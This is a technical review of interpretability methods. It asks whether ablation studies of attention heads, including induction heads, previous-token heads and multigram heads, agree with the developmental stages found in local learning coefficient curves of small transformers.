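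The choice of metric alone can change the measured onset of a mechanism. Suppose a vocabulary has 5,000 equally likely tokens, and a head steadily raises the correct token's logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability). When the head has added 4 to the logit, the probability has risen from 0.02% to only about 1%. It reaches 50% when the head has added about 8.5. A threshold on the logit could therefore put the onset thousands of steps earlier than a threshold on the probability would. Accuracy is worse still, because it doesn't change until the correct token has the highest logit. Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring the difference in logits between the right answer and a plausible wrong one, partly because measuring probability can miss components that hurt performance.

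Even with the metric fixed, the threshold can determine which boundary the onset matches. Suppose the damage from ablation follows an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + (10,000/t)⁶), which reaches half its final value at step 10,000. A threshold of 1% of the final value puts the onset at about step 4,650, which matches none of the four boundaries. A threshold of 10% puts it at about 6,930, which matches the boundary at 6,500 and, more loosely, the one at 8,500. A threshold of 50% puts it at 10,000, which matches only the boundary at 8,500. Because the mechanism is the same in all three cases, a researcher should report the onset for a range of thresholds and give little weight to a match that holds at only one.

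Relative thresholds can also misdate an onset. Zhang and Nanda count a head as detected if its effect lies two standard deviations from the average over all heads. This works for one finished model. Applied to each checkpoint, it could detect a tiny effect early in training, when all the other heads have almost none, and miss a larger one later, when several heads have strong effects. A threshold for dating an onset should stay the same throughout training.

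Backup components can hide a mechanism that is already working. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) ablated individual attention heads in Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, across a million tokens of its training data. It compared each head's normal direct contribution to the output with how much the output changed after ablation. For many heads in the later layers, the output changed by less than that contribution because other components partly compensated. This self-repair appeared across model sizes and families, so it isn't peculiar to one circuit.

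The compensation has more than one source. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studies name completion in GPT-2 small, where certain heads copy the right name to the output. After those heads were removed, backup heads attended more to the name and copied it more strongly. Other heads, which normally lower the name's score, attended less to it and so lowered its score less. Two of these suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the compensation. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), one backup head contributes only 0.07 to the gap between the right and wrong names in the intact model but 0.21 once the main heads are removed, so ablating it alone would make it look almost irrelevant.

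Redundancy also affects induction heads. In the small network of *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, removing the strongest second-layer head lowered accuracy by about 1%, and removing any other single second-layer head had almost no effect. When the researchers instead removed every second-layer head but one, the strongest head alone reached about 98% accuracy, and other heads also did well alone. Removing only one head at a time would have suggested that most of them did nothing.

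A backup that forms before the main head will make the main head appear to form later than it does. If the backup forms afterwards, the damage from ablating the main head may peak and then decline, even though the mechanism as a whole is still getting stronger. The remedy is to ablate the candidates together as well as separately, and to test what each can do when the others are off.

Finally, ablation measures when the model starts to depend on a component, which may be long after the component formed. For example, a previous-token head could settle into its attention pattern at step 2,000 but have little effect until an induction head starts reading its output at step 9,000. Ablation would date the head's onset to step 9,000, so a boundary at step 8,500 would seem to match it, even though the head formed 6,500 steps before that boundary. Attention scores and weight measurements can help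 date the formation itself. Barez and colleagues also warn that internal and behavioral changes need not happen at the same time or be equally abrupt.

### Changing the mechanism during training

A toy model in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* shows what an intervention during training can reveal that checkpoints can't. Three vectors a, b and c have to learn target values a*, b* and c*, and the loss depends only on their products:

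L = ½ · Σ (a*ᵢ b*ⱼ c*ₖ − aᵢ bⱼ cₖ)², summed over all i, j and k

The gradient for each vector is multiplied by the values of the other two. If all three start small, none can learn quickly until the others have grown, so the loss stays on a plateau and then drops suddenly. With b and c clamped, meaning held at their targets from the start, a learned smoothly and the loss fell exponentially.

They also tried the equivalent test at checkpoints. They trained all three vectors normally, then substituted the target values of b and c at each checkpoint and measured the loss. The loss still dropped suddenly across checkpoints, because a had changed suddenly in the normal run. The test correctly dated the change in a, but it couldn't show that the timing depended on b and c. Similarly, a head could form at a stage boundary because the timing of both depended on some third component.

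The experiment by Chen and colleagues is closer to what a test of stage boundaries would need. They studied BERT, a language model that learns to fill in masked words. During training, some of its heads start attending to grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. This structure appears abruptly, alongside a steep drop in the loss, and shortly afterwards the model gets much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. To find out whether the ability depended on the structure, they added a term to the loss:

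L = L_BERT + c · Σ s(i, j)

Here L_BERT is the ordinary loss, s(i, j) is the largest attention weight between two grammatically connected words i and j, and c is a constant. A positive c penalizes the structure and a negative c rewards it.

With the structure suppressed throughout training, neither jump clearly appeared. After 100,000 steps the model scored 0.67 on the grammar test, compared with 0.74 for normal training. Brief suppression made the structure appear sooner and more strongly, while longer suppression delayed and weakened it. The jump in grammatical ability still came after the structure, however early or late the structure appeared. This is better evidence than a single run with the structure blocked, because an unrelated side effect of the suppression penalty would be unlikely to shift in time with the structure.

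Chen and colleagues found no significant correlation between the structure and grammatical ability in finished models across 25 random seeds. Someone who looked only at finished models might have concluded that the two were unrelated.

The same design would work for the LLC. Researchers would delay a mechanism by a different amount in each run, estimate each LLC curve, and check whether the boundaries move with the mechanism. Researchers have already intervened on induction circuits during training, but those experiments would help here only if they also tracked the LLC. The table gives the results to expect under each explanation.

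| Change during training | If the mechanism produces the LLC change | If degeneracy drives the mechanism | If something else causes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the mechanism | The LLC change shrinks or disappears | The LLC change still occurs | The LLC change still occurs |
| Delay the mechanism | The boundaries around it move later | The boundaries stay | The boundaries stay |
| Alter degeneracy without touching the mechanism | The mechanism keeps its date | The mechanism's date moves | The mechanism keeps its date |

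Influence could also run both ways, and then both the LLC change and the mechanism would respond. Blocking or delaying the mechanism can't distinguish between the last two columns. It can therefore support or undermine the claim that the mechanism produces the LLC change, but it can't establish that degeneracy drives the mechanism.

Real results would be less clear-cut than the table. When Chen and colleagues suppressed the grammatical structure in BERT, the loss had a new break at around step 6,000, earlier than the usual one, as the model learned a competing strategy. An LLC boundary might likewise move because something else formed in the mechanism's place. The timing of the intervention also matters, since they got their worst models when they lifted the suppression in the middle of that early transition. A control run with a similar penalty on an unrelated component would help separate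 the effect of the missing mechanism from the effect of disturbing training.

Clamping a head's attention pattern could also lower the LLC estimate from the first step, whether or not the mechanism would have affected it later. The weights that normally compute the pattern no longer affect the loss, so they contribute nothing to the LLC. Removing the clamp before sampling doesn't fully solve this, because training never fitted those weights to produce the pattern. It would be better to compare when the boundaries occur than how high the LLC curves are, and to include a run with a clamp on a control head.

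Testing whether degeneracy drives a mechanism is harder still, because it's difficult to alter the landscape without altering the training in other ways. Take a model with one weight w and loss w², and replace w with u³. The model can represent the same functions as before, but the loss is now u⁶ and the LLC at the minimum falls from 1/2 to 1/6. The gradient also changes, from 2w to 6u⁵, so training becomes much slower near the minimum. If a mechanism formed later in training after a change like this, the smaller gradients could explain the delay. A defender of the claim might reply that small gradients are how degeneracy would be expected to influence training. Settling this would require two landscapes that differ in degeneracy but give similar gradients along the training path, and it isn't obvious how to construct them for a transformer.

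## Do interventions on induction heads agree with the stage boundaries?

Researchers have ablated induction heads throughout training and, in other experiments, changed when the heads form, but they used different models from the one that Hoogland and colleagues divided into stages. No published study appears to have both ablated the induction heads at every checkpoint of a run and estimated that run's LLC curve, so any comparison has to be indirect. It can show whether the parts of the circuit form in the same order, but not whether they form at the same step.

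In Hoogland and colleagues' language model, previous-token attention starts rising at step 6,500, when stage LM3 begins. Prefix matching rises during LM4, which runs from step 8,500 to step 17,000.

### Ablations throughout training

The closest work to a full series of interventions is a 2022 study by Olsson and colleagues. They trained twelve small transformers with one to six layers, half of them without multilayer perceptrons. They trained each model for 10,000 steps on about 10 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 50 steps. They then removed attention heads one at a time across these checkpoints, for more than 50,000 ablations in total, and recorded the loss on 10,000 examples. They measured in-context learning as the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th.

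In these models, in-context learning improved abruptly between about 1 and 3 billion tokens (roughly steps 1,000 to 3,000), and heads with high prefix-matching scores appeared in the same window. In ablations of the attention-only models, those heads accounted for almost all in-context learning from the start of the window to the end of training. The heads therefore began contributing to in-context learning at about the time their attention pattern appeared. If the same is true of Hoogland and colleagues' model, which has a similar design, ablating its induction heads should begin to reduce in-context learning early in LM4. This is the best interventional support for the stage account, although it comes from another model.

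The ablations can't do the same for LM3, because Olsson and colleagues froze the attention patterns. They ran the model once to record every pattern, then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and all the patterns forced to their recorded values. A previous-token head contributes to the induction circuit by changing where the induction head attends, and freezing the patterns preserves that contribution. So these ablations could remove a previous-token head and leave the induction circuit working.

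A replication published alongside the paper partly fills this gap for trained models. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replaced a previous-token head's attention with perfect attention to the preceding token, which recovered 99% of the loss difference produced by ablating the head. A similar idealized pattern for the induction head recovered about 65%, or 75% when it could also match two preceding tokens. Repeating these substitutions at every checkpoint would help show when each head forms.

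The in-context learning score is also an awkward measure here because ablating most of the other heads raised it. Olsson and colleagues suggest that when an ablation damages ordinary predictions, the context can make up for more of the damage, so the gap in loss between late and early tokens widens even though the model has got worse.

There is much less evidence for larger models. Olsson and colleagues had no complete ablations for their models of 13 million to 13 billion parameters, and only 14 or 15 checkpoints of each, mostly with the step number doubling from one to the next. A stage from step 8,500 to step 17,000 would contain only one of those checkpoints.

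### Changing when the heads can form

Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. An attention head decides where to look by comparing a query from the current position with a key from each earlier one. In a one-layer model, the key at a position carries no information about the token before it, so a head has no way to search for "whatever followed A". Their "smeared key" models remove this obstacle by mixing each key with the one before it:

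k_j ← s·k_j + (1 − s)·k_{j−1}

The model learns a separate value of s, between 0 and 1, for each head. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, which they otherwise barely did, and two-layer models developed it earlier than unmodified ones. Olsson and colleagues rate this as medium-strength evidence for small models and weak evidence for large ones, where other mechanisms might also contribute.

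The experiment shows that access to the previous token limits how early induction can appear. It would also be a good test of the LLC stages. If LM3 reflects previous-token heads forming for induction, a smeared-key model should shorten or skip LM3 but still go through something like LM4. Smearing the keys adds only one weight per head, so it is unlikely to distort the LLC estimate much by itself. The result could still be ambiguous, because previous-token heads might form anyway to help with memorized sequences.

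### Holding parts of the circuit fixed

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* goes further by controlling individual parts of the circuit while the network trains. The task uses images of handwritten characters from the Omniglot dataset. The network sees two characters, each followed by a label, then another character of the same class as one of the two, and has to give the matching label. The labels are reshuffled for every sequence, so memorizing which label belongs to which character doesn't help.

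The network, a two-layer attention-only transformer, first learns to choose between the two labels in its context, which makes it right half the time. The loss plateaus for a while, then falls suddenly as induction heads form.

To find out why the fall is sudden, the researchers clamped activations throughout training while the rest of the network went on learning. They kept only one second-layer head active and divided the circuit into three parts. The first-layer part attends to the previous token and copies it forward, the matching part compares the current character with those copies, and the copying part carries the chosen label to the output.

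| Clamped from the start | Left to learn | What the loss did |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a fall over about 200,000 iterations |
| One first-layer head's attention to the previous token | Everything else | Plateau and fall much as before |
| The whole first-layer part | Matching and copying | Sharper fall, over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | First-layer part and matching | Small plateau, then a fall over about 50,000 iterations |
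| First-layer part and copying | Matching | Closer to a smooth exponential fall |
| First-layer part and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential fall |

The network learned each half of the second layer's function fairly smoothly when it had nothing else to learn. The loss fell suddenly when several unfinished parts had to develop together, as in the three-vector toy model from the same paper.

The most useful row for the LLC stages is the one in which the researchers supplied perfect previous-token attention from the first step. Doing so made little difference to the shape of the fall. Hoogland and colleagues track this attention through LM3, but in this network it was not what delayed the other parts.

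Which part was slowest also depended on the data. Adding character classes delayed matching but not copying, while adding labels delayed copying but not matching. Either change made the induction heads form later. Two runs could therefore have the same delay for different reasons, and prefix matching would reveal only some of them because it doesn't measure copying. Hoogland and colleagues report no separate measure of copying, so their heads could have become useful after prefix matching rose.

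The dates don't transfer to language models. In the Omniglot task, a model can get past the plateau only by using the context, but a language model can lower its loss for thousands of steps by learning common sequences, as Hoogland and colleagues' model did in stages LM1 and LM2.

### Newer ablations

Recent studies have mostly ablated induction heads in trained models, so they can't show when anything changed during training, but they show what a study across training checkpoints would have to control for.

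*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found high induction scores (0.87 to 0.98) in all eight small open models it examined. It then zeroed the top-scoring head in each model and compared the damage with that from ablating random heads. The effect was clear in OPT-125M and Pythia-160M, borderline in Pythia-410M, and weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family. Ablating the multilayer perceptron in the same layer did comparable or greater damage. The weak effects matter here because the stage account uses attention scores to determine when induction heads form.

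Ablating only the top head may also be the wrong test. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), removing three heads from Pythia 1B cut its accuracy on an artificial induction task from 4.05% to 0.25%, and it took eleven heads to reach zero. In OLMo 1B, removing two heads cut accuracy from 1.00% to 0.05%. Both models were poor at this task before any heads were removed. An ablation series that followed only one head would miss more of the mechanism in Pythia than in OLMo.

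The result also depends on which behavior is measured. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) separates induction heads from function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate, and credits the function-vector heads with driving in-context learning. Because the two kinds of head have correlated scores, the researchers excluded the top 2% of one kind when ablating the other. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) uses the same precaution. In two of its models, which repeat layers or add them during training, the damage from ablating induction heads grew with position in the text, while the damage from ablating function-vector heads largely leveled off, so an onset measured on the 50th token could differ from one measured on the 500th. This matters less in a two-layer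 attention-only model, where Olsson and colleagues see no serious alternative to induction heads.

### Predicting when the heads emerge

If induction heads appeared at a predictable step, researchers could compare the prediction with the LLC boundaries without ablating anything. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, offer a formula for this:

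U = T / (B^0.37 · C^0.62), with T = e^13.26 ≈ 574,000

Here U is the number of training steps before the heads emerge, B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. They fitted a series of straight lines to the best head's prefix-matching curve and defined emergence as the first bend. After converting steps to tokens, they found a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed emergence in models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference.

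Hoogland and colleagues' language model has a context of 1,024 tokens. At that length, the formula predicts emergence at about step 7,800 for a batch of one sequence, 2,800 for a batch of 16 and 1,300 for a batch of 128. The predicted emergence comes before step 8,500 for every batch size, and it falls in LM2 for batches of between 2 and about 340 sequences. The reported rise in prefix matching, however, is in LM4.

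This conflict may be less serious than it looks, because the formula also seems to predict emergence too early for Olsson and colleagues' small models. They trained on about a million tokens per step in contexts of 8,192, so the formula predicts emergence at just under 0.4 billion tokens, but it was observed at 1 to 3 billion. One likely reason is that the formula has no term for the learning rate, which Olsson and colleagues increased gradually over the first 1.5 billion tokens. Hoogland and colleagues' model is also far smaller than any in the fitted range. Its vocabulary of 5,000 tokens, a tenth the size of GPT-2's, doesn't help to explain the gap, because if vocabulary acts like the number of labels in the Omniglot task, a small one should make copying easier and the heads form earlier.

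The disagreement could also come from different definitions of emergence. Aoyama and colleagues would count a slight bend in the prefix-matching curve during LM2 as emergence, but such a bend would be easy to overlook beside a much larger rise in LM4. Fitting the same straight lines to Hoogland and colleagues' curve would quickly show whether this explains the disagreement.

Aoyama and colleagues repeated six combinations of batch and context size with two more random seeds, and the point at which induction heads emerged hardly moved. Extra seeds are therefore unlikely to vary the timing enough for a test, and it would be better to deliberately change when the heads emerge. Changing the batch size would do this, but it would probably shift the other stages too.

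Changing the training data is more selective. *Patterning* (2026) identifies training samples that influence the induction circuit, many of which contain repeated sequences, and gives them more or less weight during training. More weight is predicted to make the circuit form earlier, and less to delay or prevent it. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) both alters the training mixture and ablates heads, comparing the removal of the most induction-like 2% of heads in each layer with the removal of the same number of random heads. Adding LLC estimates to either design would show whether the boundaries around LM4 shift when induction heads form earlier or later.

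### The same order, but no single date

The table sets the LLC account beside the interventions. Only the middle column comes from a model with LLC stages.

| Part of the circuit | When it changes in the LLC account | What interventions on other models found |
|---|---|---|
| Second-layer heads read from first-layer heads | From near the start of LM2, about step 900 | Olsson and colleagues' ablations leave the route to the induction head's attention intact |
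| Previous-token attention | Small rise in LM2, then LM3 and LM4 | Supplying it from the start barely changes the sudden fall in loss |
| Prefix matching | LM4 | Ablated induction heads matter from the start of the window in which they form |
| Copying the attended token | No separate measure | Can delay the whole circuit when there are more labels |

The best argument for agreement is the order in which the induction circuit forms, but this is weak evidence for where the boundaries are. Previous-token attention rises in one stage and prefix matching in the next, as the mechanism requires. Because the mechanism requires this order, accurate measurements would probably show it even if the boundaries were in completely different places.

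Ablation might not even reproduce the order. On repeated random tokens, both heads would probably start to matter in LM4, when the induction head starts using the previous-token head's output, so no onset would match the boundary at 6,500. On common three- and four-token sequences, the previous-token heads might start to matter in LM2, before that boundary.

The main objection to claiming agreement is that the induction circuit doesn't form at a single point in training. Its formation, from the first composition between its heads to the rise in prefix matching, spans three stages and includes all four boundaries between stages. A researcher could therefore match the boundary at step 900 by choosing the composition score, the one at 6,500 by choosing previous-token attention, or the one at 8,500 by choosing prefix matching. Which heads belong to the circuit is also open to dispute, since *Embryology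 of a Language Model* (2025) includes one that attends to the current token, though it still assigns the circuit's development to LM3 and LM4.

However, the early composition was not specific to the final circuit. The future induction heads first read from several first-layer heads. Their composition with the other heads declined only later, while they kept reading from the previous-token heads. The weights may have overlapped in LM2 without doing anything that resembles induction. This doesn't support the idea that one boundary marks the formation of the circuit, but it is consistent with the narrower claim that the induction heads start to work during LM4. The attention scores and the improvement in in-context learning support that claim, and Olsson and colleagues' ablations make it more plausible.

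A direct test would cut the connection between the previous-token heads and the keys of the induction heads at every checkpoint from step 900, and measure the loss on repeated random tokens. If the cut had no effect before step 8,500, the earlier composition would count as preparation, and the boundary would mark the start of a working circuit. If the cut raised the loss at step 4,000, the circuit would already have been in use more than a stage before that boundary. The test needs only a few evaluations of a small model at each checkpoint, far less compute than the LLC curve that Hoogland and colleagues have already produced.

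## Do the curves of single attention heads match what ablating those heads shows?

A whole-model LLC curve doesn't show which part of the network changed between two stage boundaries. To find out, George Wang, Jesse Hoogland and colleagues estimated a separate curve for each attention head in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. They used the same two-layer language model and training run that Hoogland and colleagues had divided into stages, and ablated every head, including both induction heads, throughout that run. Their work therefore provides a direct comparison between ablations and LLC stages, so the evidence on induction heads doesn't have to come entirely from other models. However, they did not formally test the match, set onset thresholds, or estimate how often a match would occur by chance.

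### Restricting the estimate to one head

The weight-refined LLC of a head is the LLC when only that head's weights, v, can vary and all the other weights, u, are held at their checkpoint value u*. The data-refined LLC lets all the weights vary but computes the loss on a different distribution, such as computer code. Researchers can also combine the two refinements.

If V(ε) is the volume of head settings near v* whose loss on the chosen data is within ε of the loss at v*, the refined LLC is

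λ = −lim log₂ [ V(ε/2) / V(ε) ], as ε goes to zero

When V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, halving the tolerance multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ), so the formula returns λ. We can also read λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify a parameter setting whose loss is twice as close to the checkpoint's. Wang and colleagues therefore treat λ as a measure of how much information a head holds about the data.

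The sampler now draws only the head's weights, with probability

p(v) ∝ exp( −nβ·ℓ′(u*, v) − (γ/2)·‖v − v*‖² )

where ℓ′ is the loss on the chosen data. In practice it computes each step from a batch of those data and discards any part of the step that would change the other weights. The estimate is still nβ times the average rise in loss.

The definition requires that no nearby setting of the head's weights has a lower loss on the chosen data. This is a stronger assumption for code than for the training text, because training never minimized the loss on code alone.

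The head curves also don't add up to the whole-model curve. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) uses the loss (u + v)² to illustrate how two weights can share a constraint. If either weight is frozen, the other has an LLC of 1/2. If both can move, a change in one can cancel a change in the other, so the LLC of the pair is also 1/2 rather than 1, the sum of the two separate LLCs.

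### What the ablations tested, and when

The model has eight heads in each layer. Heads are labelled layer:head, with both numbers counted from zero, so 1:6 is in the second layer. Heads 0:1 and 0:4 are the previous-token heads, and 1:6 and 1:7 are the induction heads. Head 0:5 attends almost entirely to the current token. Wang and colleagues call the other eleven multigram heads, because ablating them mostly harms the prediction of multigrams (common sequences of tokens, with or without gaps).

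To find out what each head does, they mean-ablated it on 100,000 training samples and collected the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most. A program then checked, in this order, whether each token completed an induction pattern, a pair of brackets, a common sequence with a gap, or a common sequence without one. Some heads' labels are much better supported than others. Bracket patterns, which include quotation marks and pairs such as "neither … nor", explained 98% of the tokens for head 1:5 but only 23.4% for head 0:7, which is also labeled a bracket head.

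Only ablations repeated during training can show when a head's role changed.

| Finding | What the ablations tested | Checkpoints | Can they date a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head curves cluster by type | Which tokens each head helps to predict | Step 50,000 | No |
| Higher values go with more multigrams | How many distinct patterns each head supports | Step 50,000 | No |
| Code separates 1:6 from 1:7 | Which repeated patterns each head supports | Step 50,000 | No |
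| 1:7 forms before 1:6 | In-context learning with the other head removed | Throughout training | Yes |
| Multigram heads change roles | Which tokens each head helps to predict | Steps 8,500 and 50,000 | Only to between those steps |
| First-layer heads support 1:5 | Loss on brackets when their effect on 1:5 is damaged | Throughout training | Yes |

To cluster the heads, Wang and colleagues joined each head's curve on ordinary text to its curve on code and tried four algorithms. When set to find two groups in the second layer, three of the four algorithms separated the induction heads from the six multigram heads. When set to find three groups in the first layer, two of the four recovered the three head types exactly.

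Picking two of the eight heads at random would select both induction heads one time in 28, so the second-layer result is probably not due to chance. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because Wang and colleagues chose the number of groups by eye. It also concerns each head's final role, since the types describe heads at the end of training. It could be possible to identify that role from a head's curve even if the curve doesn't bend at the step where the head took on the role.

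The link with memorization has a similar limit. Among the multigram heads, the number of distinct patterns found by ablation accounts for 78% of the variation in final refined LLC in the first layer and 81% in the second. These correlations are strong but come from only five and six heads, respectively, so one unusual head could change either figure a lot.

The two induction heads have nearly identical final local learning coefficients on ordinary text. On code, head 1:6 has a clearly higher value, so Wang and colleagues predicted that it specializes in the kinds of repetition common in code. They then ablated each head and looked at the examples where ablation hurt performance most. The examples for 1:6 contained more punctuation and special characters, which fits the prediction. This is a useful check because they made the prediction first, although they judged it from a selection of examples.

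### Dating the two induction heads

The code curves also suggested that the induction heads formed at different times, since the curve of 1:7 peaked several thousand steps before that of 1:6. Wang and colleagues tested this using Olsson and colleagues' in-context learning score, which falls as in-context learning improves. Throughout training, they removed one induction head by mean ablation and measured the score. With 1:7 removed, the score fell around the step where the code curve of 1:6 peaked, and with 1:6 removed, it fell around the peak for 1:7. When they sampled the weights of both heads together, the code curve peaked about when the intact model's score stopped falling.

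This is the study's best evidence that a turning point in an LLC curve marks something an intervention can confirm. Removing the other induction head also reduces the risk that one head masks the other's contribution.

The main weakness is that the matches were judged by eye. The criterion also varies a little, since the peak for a single head is matched to the fall in the score and the joint peak to the end of the fall. Having curves for both ordinary text and code gave more than one chance of finding a match. The peaks belong to individual heads measured on code, so the result doesn't directly validate any boundary in the whole-model curve.

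### The multigram circuit

Wang and colleagues also propose a circuit in which first-layer heads help second-layer heads predict multigrams that are too complex for one layer. They found the first signs of it by replacing the training text's next tokens with the predictions of a trained one-layer transformer. The loss is then the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the two-layer model's predictions are from the one-layer model's. With this loss, the refined LLC indicates how much information a head holds about patterns that one layer can predict.

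Early in training, the heads' values on these data were similar to their values on ordinary text. They began to diverge around LM3 (steps 6,500 to 8,500), as the first-layer multigram heads' values on the one-layer data fell and those of the second-layer multigram heads rose. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first-layer heads were shifting from simple multigrams to a supporting role.

Their ablations at two checkpoints fit this account. At step 8,500, head 0:7 helped complete words such as "transient" and "transactions". By step 50,000, ablating it mainly harmed the prediction of closing brackets. Head 0:0 at first helped predict "ago" in phrases like "one year ago", but head 1:0 later took over this role, leaving 0:0 to complete words such as "Santiago". These changes of role are clear, but they could have happened at any time in the 41,500 steps between the checkpoints.

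Wang and colleagues ran a more precise test using path patching, which changes one component's effect on another while leaving its other effects alone. They mean-ablated the first-layer multigram heads, recorded the resulting output of head 1:5, and inserted that output into an otherwise normal run. On nested brackets, such as a quotation inside parentheses, this raised the loss from around the point in training they had predicted. On unnested parentheses, it also raised the loss during LM4 but had little effect by the end of training.

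Head 1:5 came to depend on the first-layer heads, and the dependence lasted for nested brackets. But the result for unnested brackets shows that the dependence during LM4 was not specific to complex patterns.

The timing is also approximate. The refined LLCs began to diverge in LM3, but the composition scores between the multigram heads of the two layers began to rise only in LM4. Wang and colleagues place the change of role around the end of LM3, which fits the boundary at step 8,500. They don't date its onset precisely enough to distinguish a change at step 8,500 from one at 7,500 or 10,000.

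### Ablating every head throughout training

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues compare the refined LLCs of all sixteen heads with their scores under zero, mean and resample ablation across training. The ablation scores are averages over all tokens, so they measure how much a head matters for text in general.

The scores of both previous-token heads rose during LM4, although Wang and colleagues describe LM3 as the stage in which previous-token heads develop. The score of induction head 1:7 also rose in LM4, as we would expect from the mechanism. This timing supports step 8,500 as the approximate start of a working induction circuit, but does not support the boundary at 6,500. However, the previous-token heads were already helping to predict ordinary sequences at step 8,500, so their scores reflect both an old role and a new one.

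The other induction head, 1:6, is harder to recognize from its ablation scores, possibly because 1:7 formed first and could partly compensate when 1:6 was missing. The experiment with the in-context learning score avoided this problem by removing 1:7.

Head 0:5's ablation score began to rise near the end of LM2, peaked during LM4 and then fell, so the rise continued across two stage boundaries. Head 0:0 had unusually high ablation scores until LM5, probably because of a temporary role, since at step 8,500 it spread its attention over the spaces in the preceding text. Its refined LLC curve, however, resembled those of the other first-layer multigram heads, the type it eventually became. For this head, the refined LLC was the better indicator of its later role, while ablation better revealed what it was doing at the time.

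For head 1:3, whether there is a match depends on the ablation method. Its score has a local peak at the boundary between LM2 and LM3 under zero ablation, but the peak isn't visible under mean or resample ablation. Someone who used only zero ablation could therefore have reported a match that the other two methods don't support.

### Changes that the whole-model curve hides

Wang and colleagues drew the whole-model stages behind their plots of the head curves. This makes the plots easier to read, but it also makes readers more likely to notice turning points near a stage boundary and overlook the rest. A fair comparison would list every turning point in every head's curve and count how many fall near a boundary. They did not publish such a count.

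The curves of single heads seem to agree only in part with the whole-model curve. In three more models trained with different random seeds, the multigram heads' curves always began to fall after LM2, but in some of these runs the whole-model curve did not fall, so there was no LM3. A fall in some heads might be offset by a rise elsewhere, or by changes in how components interact.

The missing stage is surprising because Hoogland and colleagues found their first four stages in all five of their runs. The two studies used slightly different sampler settings, which may partly explain the difference.

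The two induction heads are another example. Hoogland and colleagues assign both to stage LM4, so no stage boundary marks the delay of several thousand steps between them.

The stage boundaries also depend partly on the data used to measure the loss. Whole-model curves computed on scientific abstracts, several human languages and other general text show roughly the same stages as the original curves, but those computed on programming languages do not, and show the growth of induction more prominently.

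The extra seeds support the link between head types and curve shapes, since groups fitted to the first run mostly carried over to the others. But two of the four runs had only one induction head, so they could not show the delay between two such heads. Wang and colleagues also tried the method on the language model Pythia-70M. They identified its previous-token head and all but one of its induction heads by comparing values on code and ordinary text. They confirmed those roles with attention scores, not ablations.

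### Why a low value can go with a large effect

Wang and colleagues describe the refined LLC as a kind of ablation that applies a typical small perturbation to a head's weights. But it can rank heads differently from an ablation that removes their output.

Suppose one head depends on a single weight a, with loss (a − 3)². Its LLC is 1/2, and setting a to zero raises the loss from 0 to 9. Another head has six weights, and each weight b adds (b − 0.5)² to the loss. Its LLC is 3, but setting all six weights to zero raises the loss by only 1.5. Ablating the first head therefore raises the loss six times as much, even though its LLC is a sixth as large.

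Bracket-matching heads such as 1:5 have relatively low refined LLCs, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the simplicity of the rule, yet ablating 1:5 sharply raises the loss on sentences with parentheses. The two measures conflicted much less on text in general. At the end of training, the order of the heads by resample-ablation score was very close to their order by refined LLC. Brackets make up only a small part of ordinary text, so a head can be essential for closing them and still have little effect on the average loss.

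Wang and colleagues accept that their estimates may be inaccurate, but they believe the estimates rank the heads correctly by their true refined LLCs. The supporting evidence is indirect, because none of it checks the order against true values in a transformer. The estimator works in networks with known LLCs, and the order of the heads fits both the ablation scores and the counts of memorized patterns.

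There is also a simple way for the order to go wrong. With exact sampling, a direction with loss ½μw² adds

½ · nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

to the estimate, where μ is the curvature. Wang and colleagues used nβ = 30 and γ = 200. At those settings, a head with ten directions of curvature 1 gets an estimate of about 0.65, and a head with two directions of curvature 100 gets about 0.94. Their true LLCs are 5 and 1, so the estimates reverse the order. Real heads may not differ this much in curvature, but the example shows that the order is not guaranteed. It may also help to explain why the final order of the heads by Hessian trace, which measures total curvature, was similar too.

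### Later work on individual components

Susceptibilities are a related family of measures that describe how the sampled weights would respond to a slight change in the data. If the change turns the loss ℓ into ℓ + h·Δℓ, the average of any quantity φ over the samples changes at the rate −nβ·Cov(φ, Δℓ) at h = 0. Choosing a φ that reflects only one head's weights gives a susceptibility for that head. *Structural Inference* (2025) uses susceptibilities to interpret small language models, and *Embryology of a Language Model* applies them to the attention heads of Hoogland and colleagues' model and three others trained the same way.

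A susceptibility can suggest which data a head responds to, but computing one doesn't involve removing the head. Susceptibilities and the refined LLC both depend on sampling nearby weights, so agreement between the two would not independently confirm a boundary.

Researchers have since applied refined LLCs and susceptibilities to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Ji and colleagues point out that these studies had no independently identified mechanism to check the results against. To provide one, they used interventions alone to identify a five-stage circuit for matching brackets in Pythia-1B. They then compared the loss geometry of all 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 multilayer perceptrons) with the effects of interventions at all 154 released checkpoints.

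Instead of the standard sampler, they used small perturbations that preserve the model's predictions. They measured the loss as the KL divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions, which makes every checkpoint an exact minimum and removes the problem of estimating an LLC partway down a slope. Near such a minimum, the curvature is given by the Fisher information matrix. If μᵢ are its eigenvalues, the quadratic part of the LLC estimate is

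½ · Σ nβμᵢ / (nβμᵢ + γ)

This is proportional to the total curvature, or Fisher trace, when nβ is small. As nβ grows, it approaches half the number of constrained directions, which is closer to what the LLC is meant to measure.

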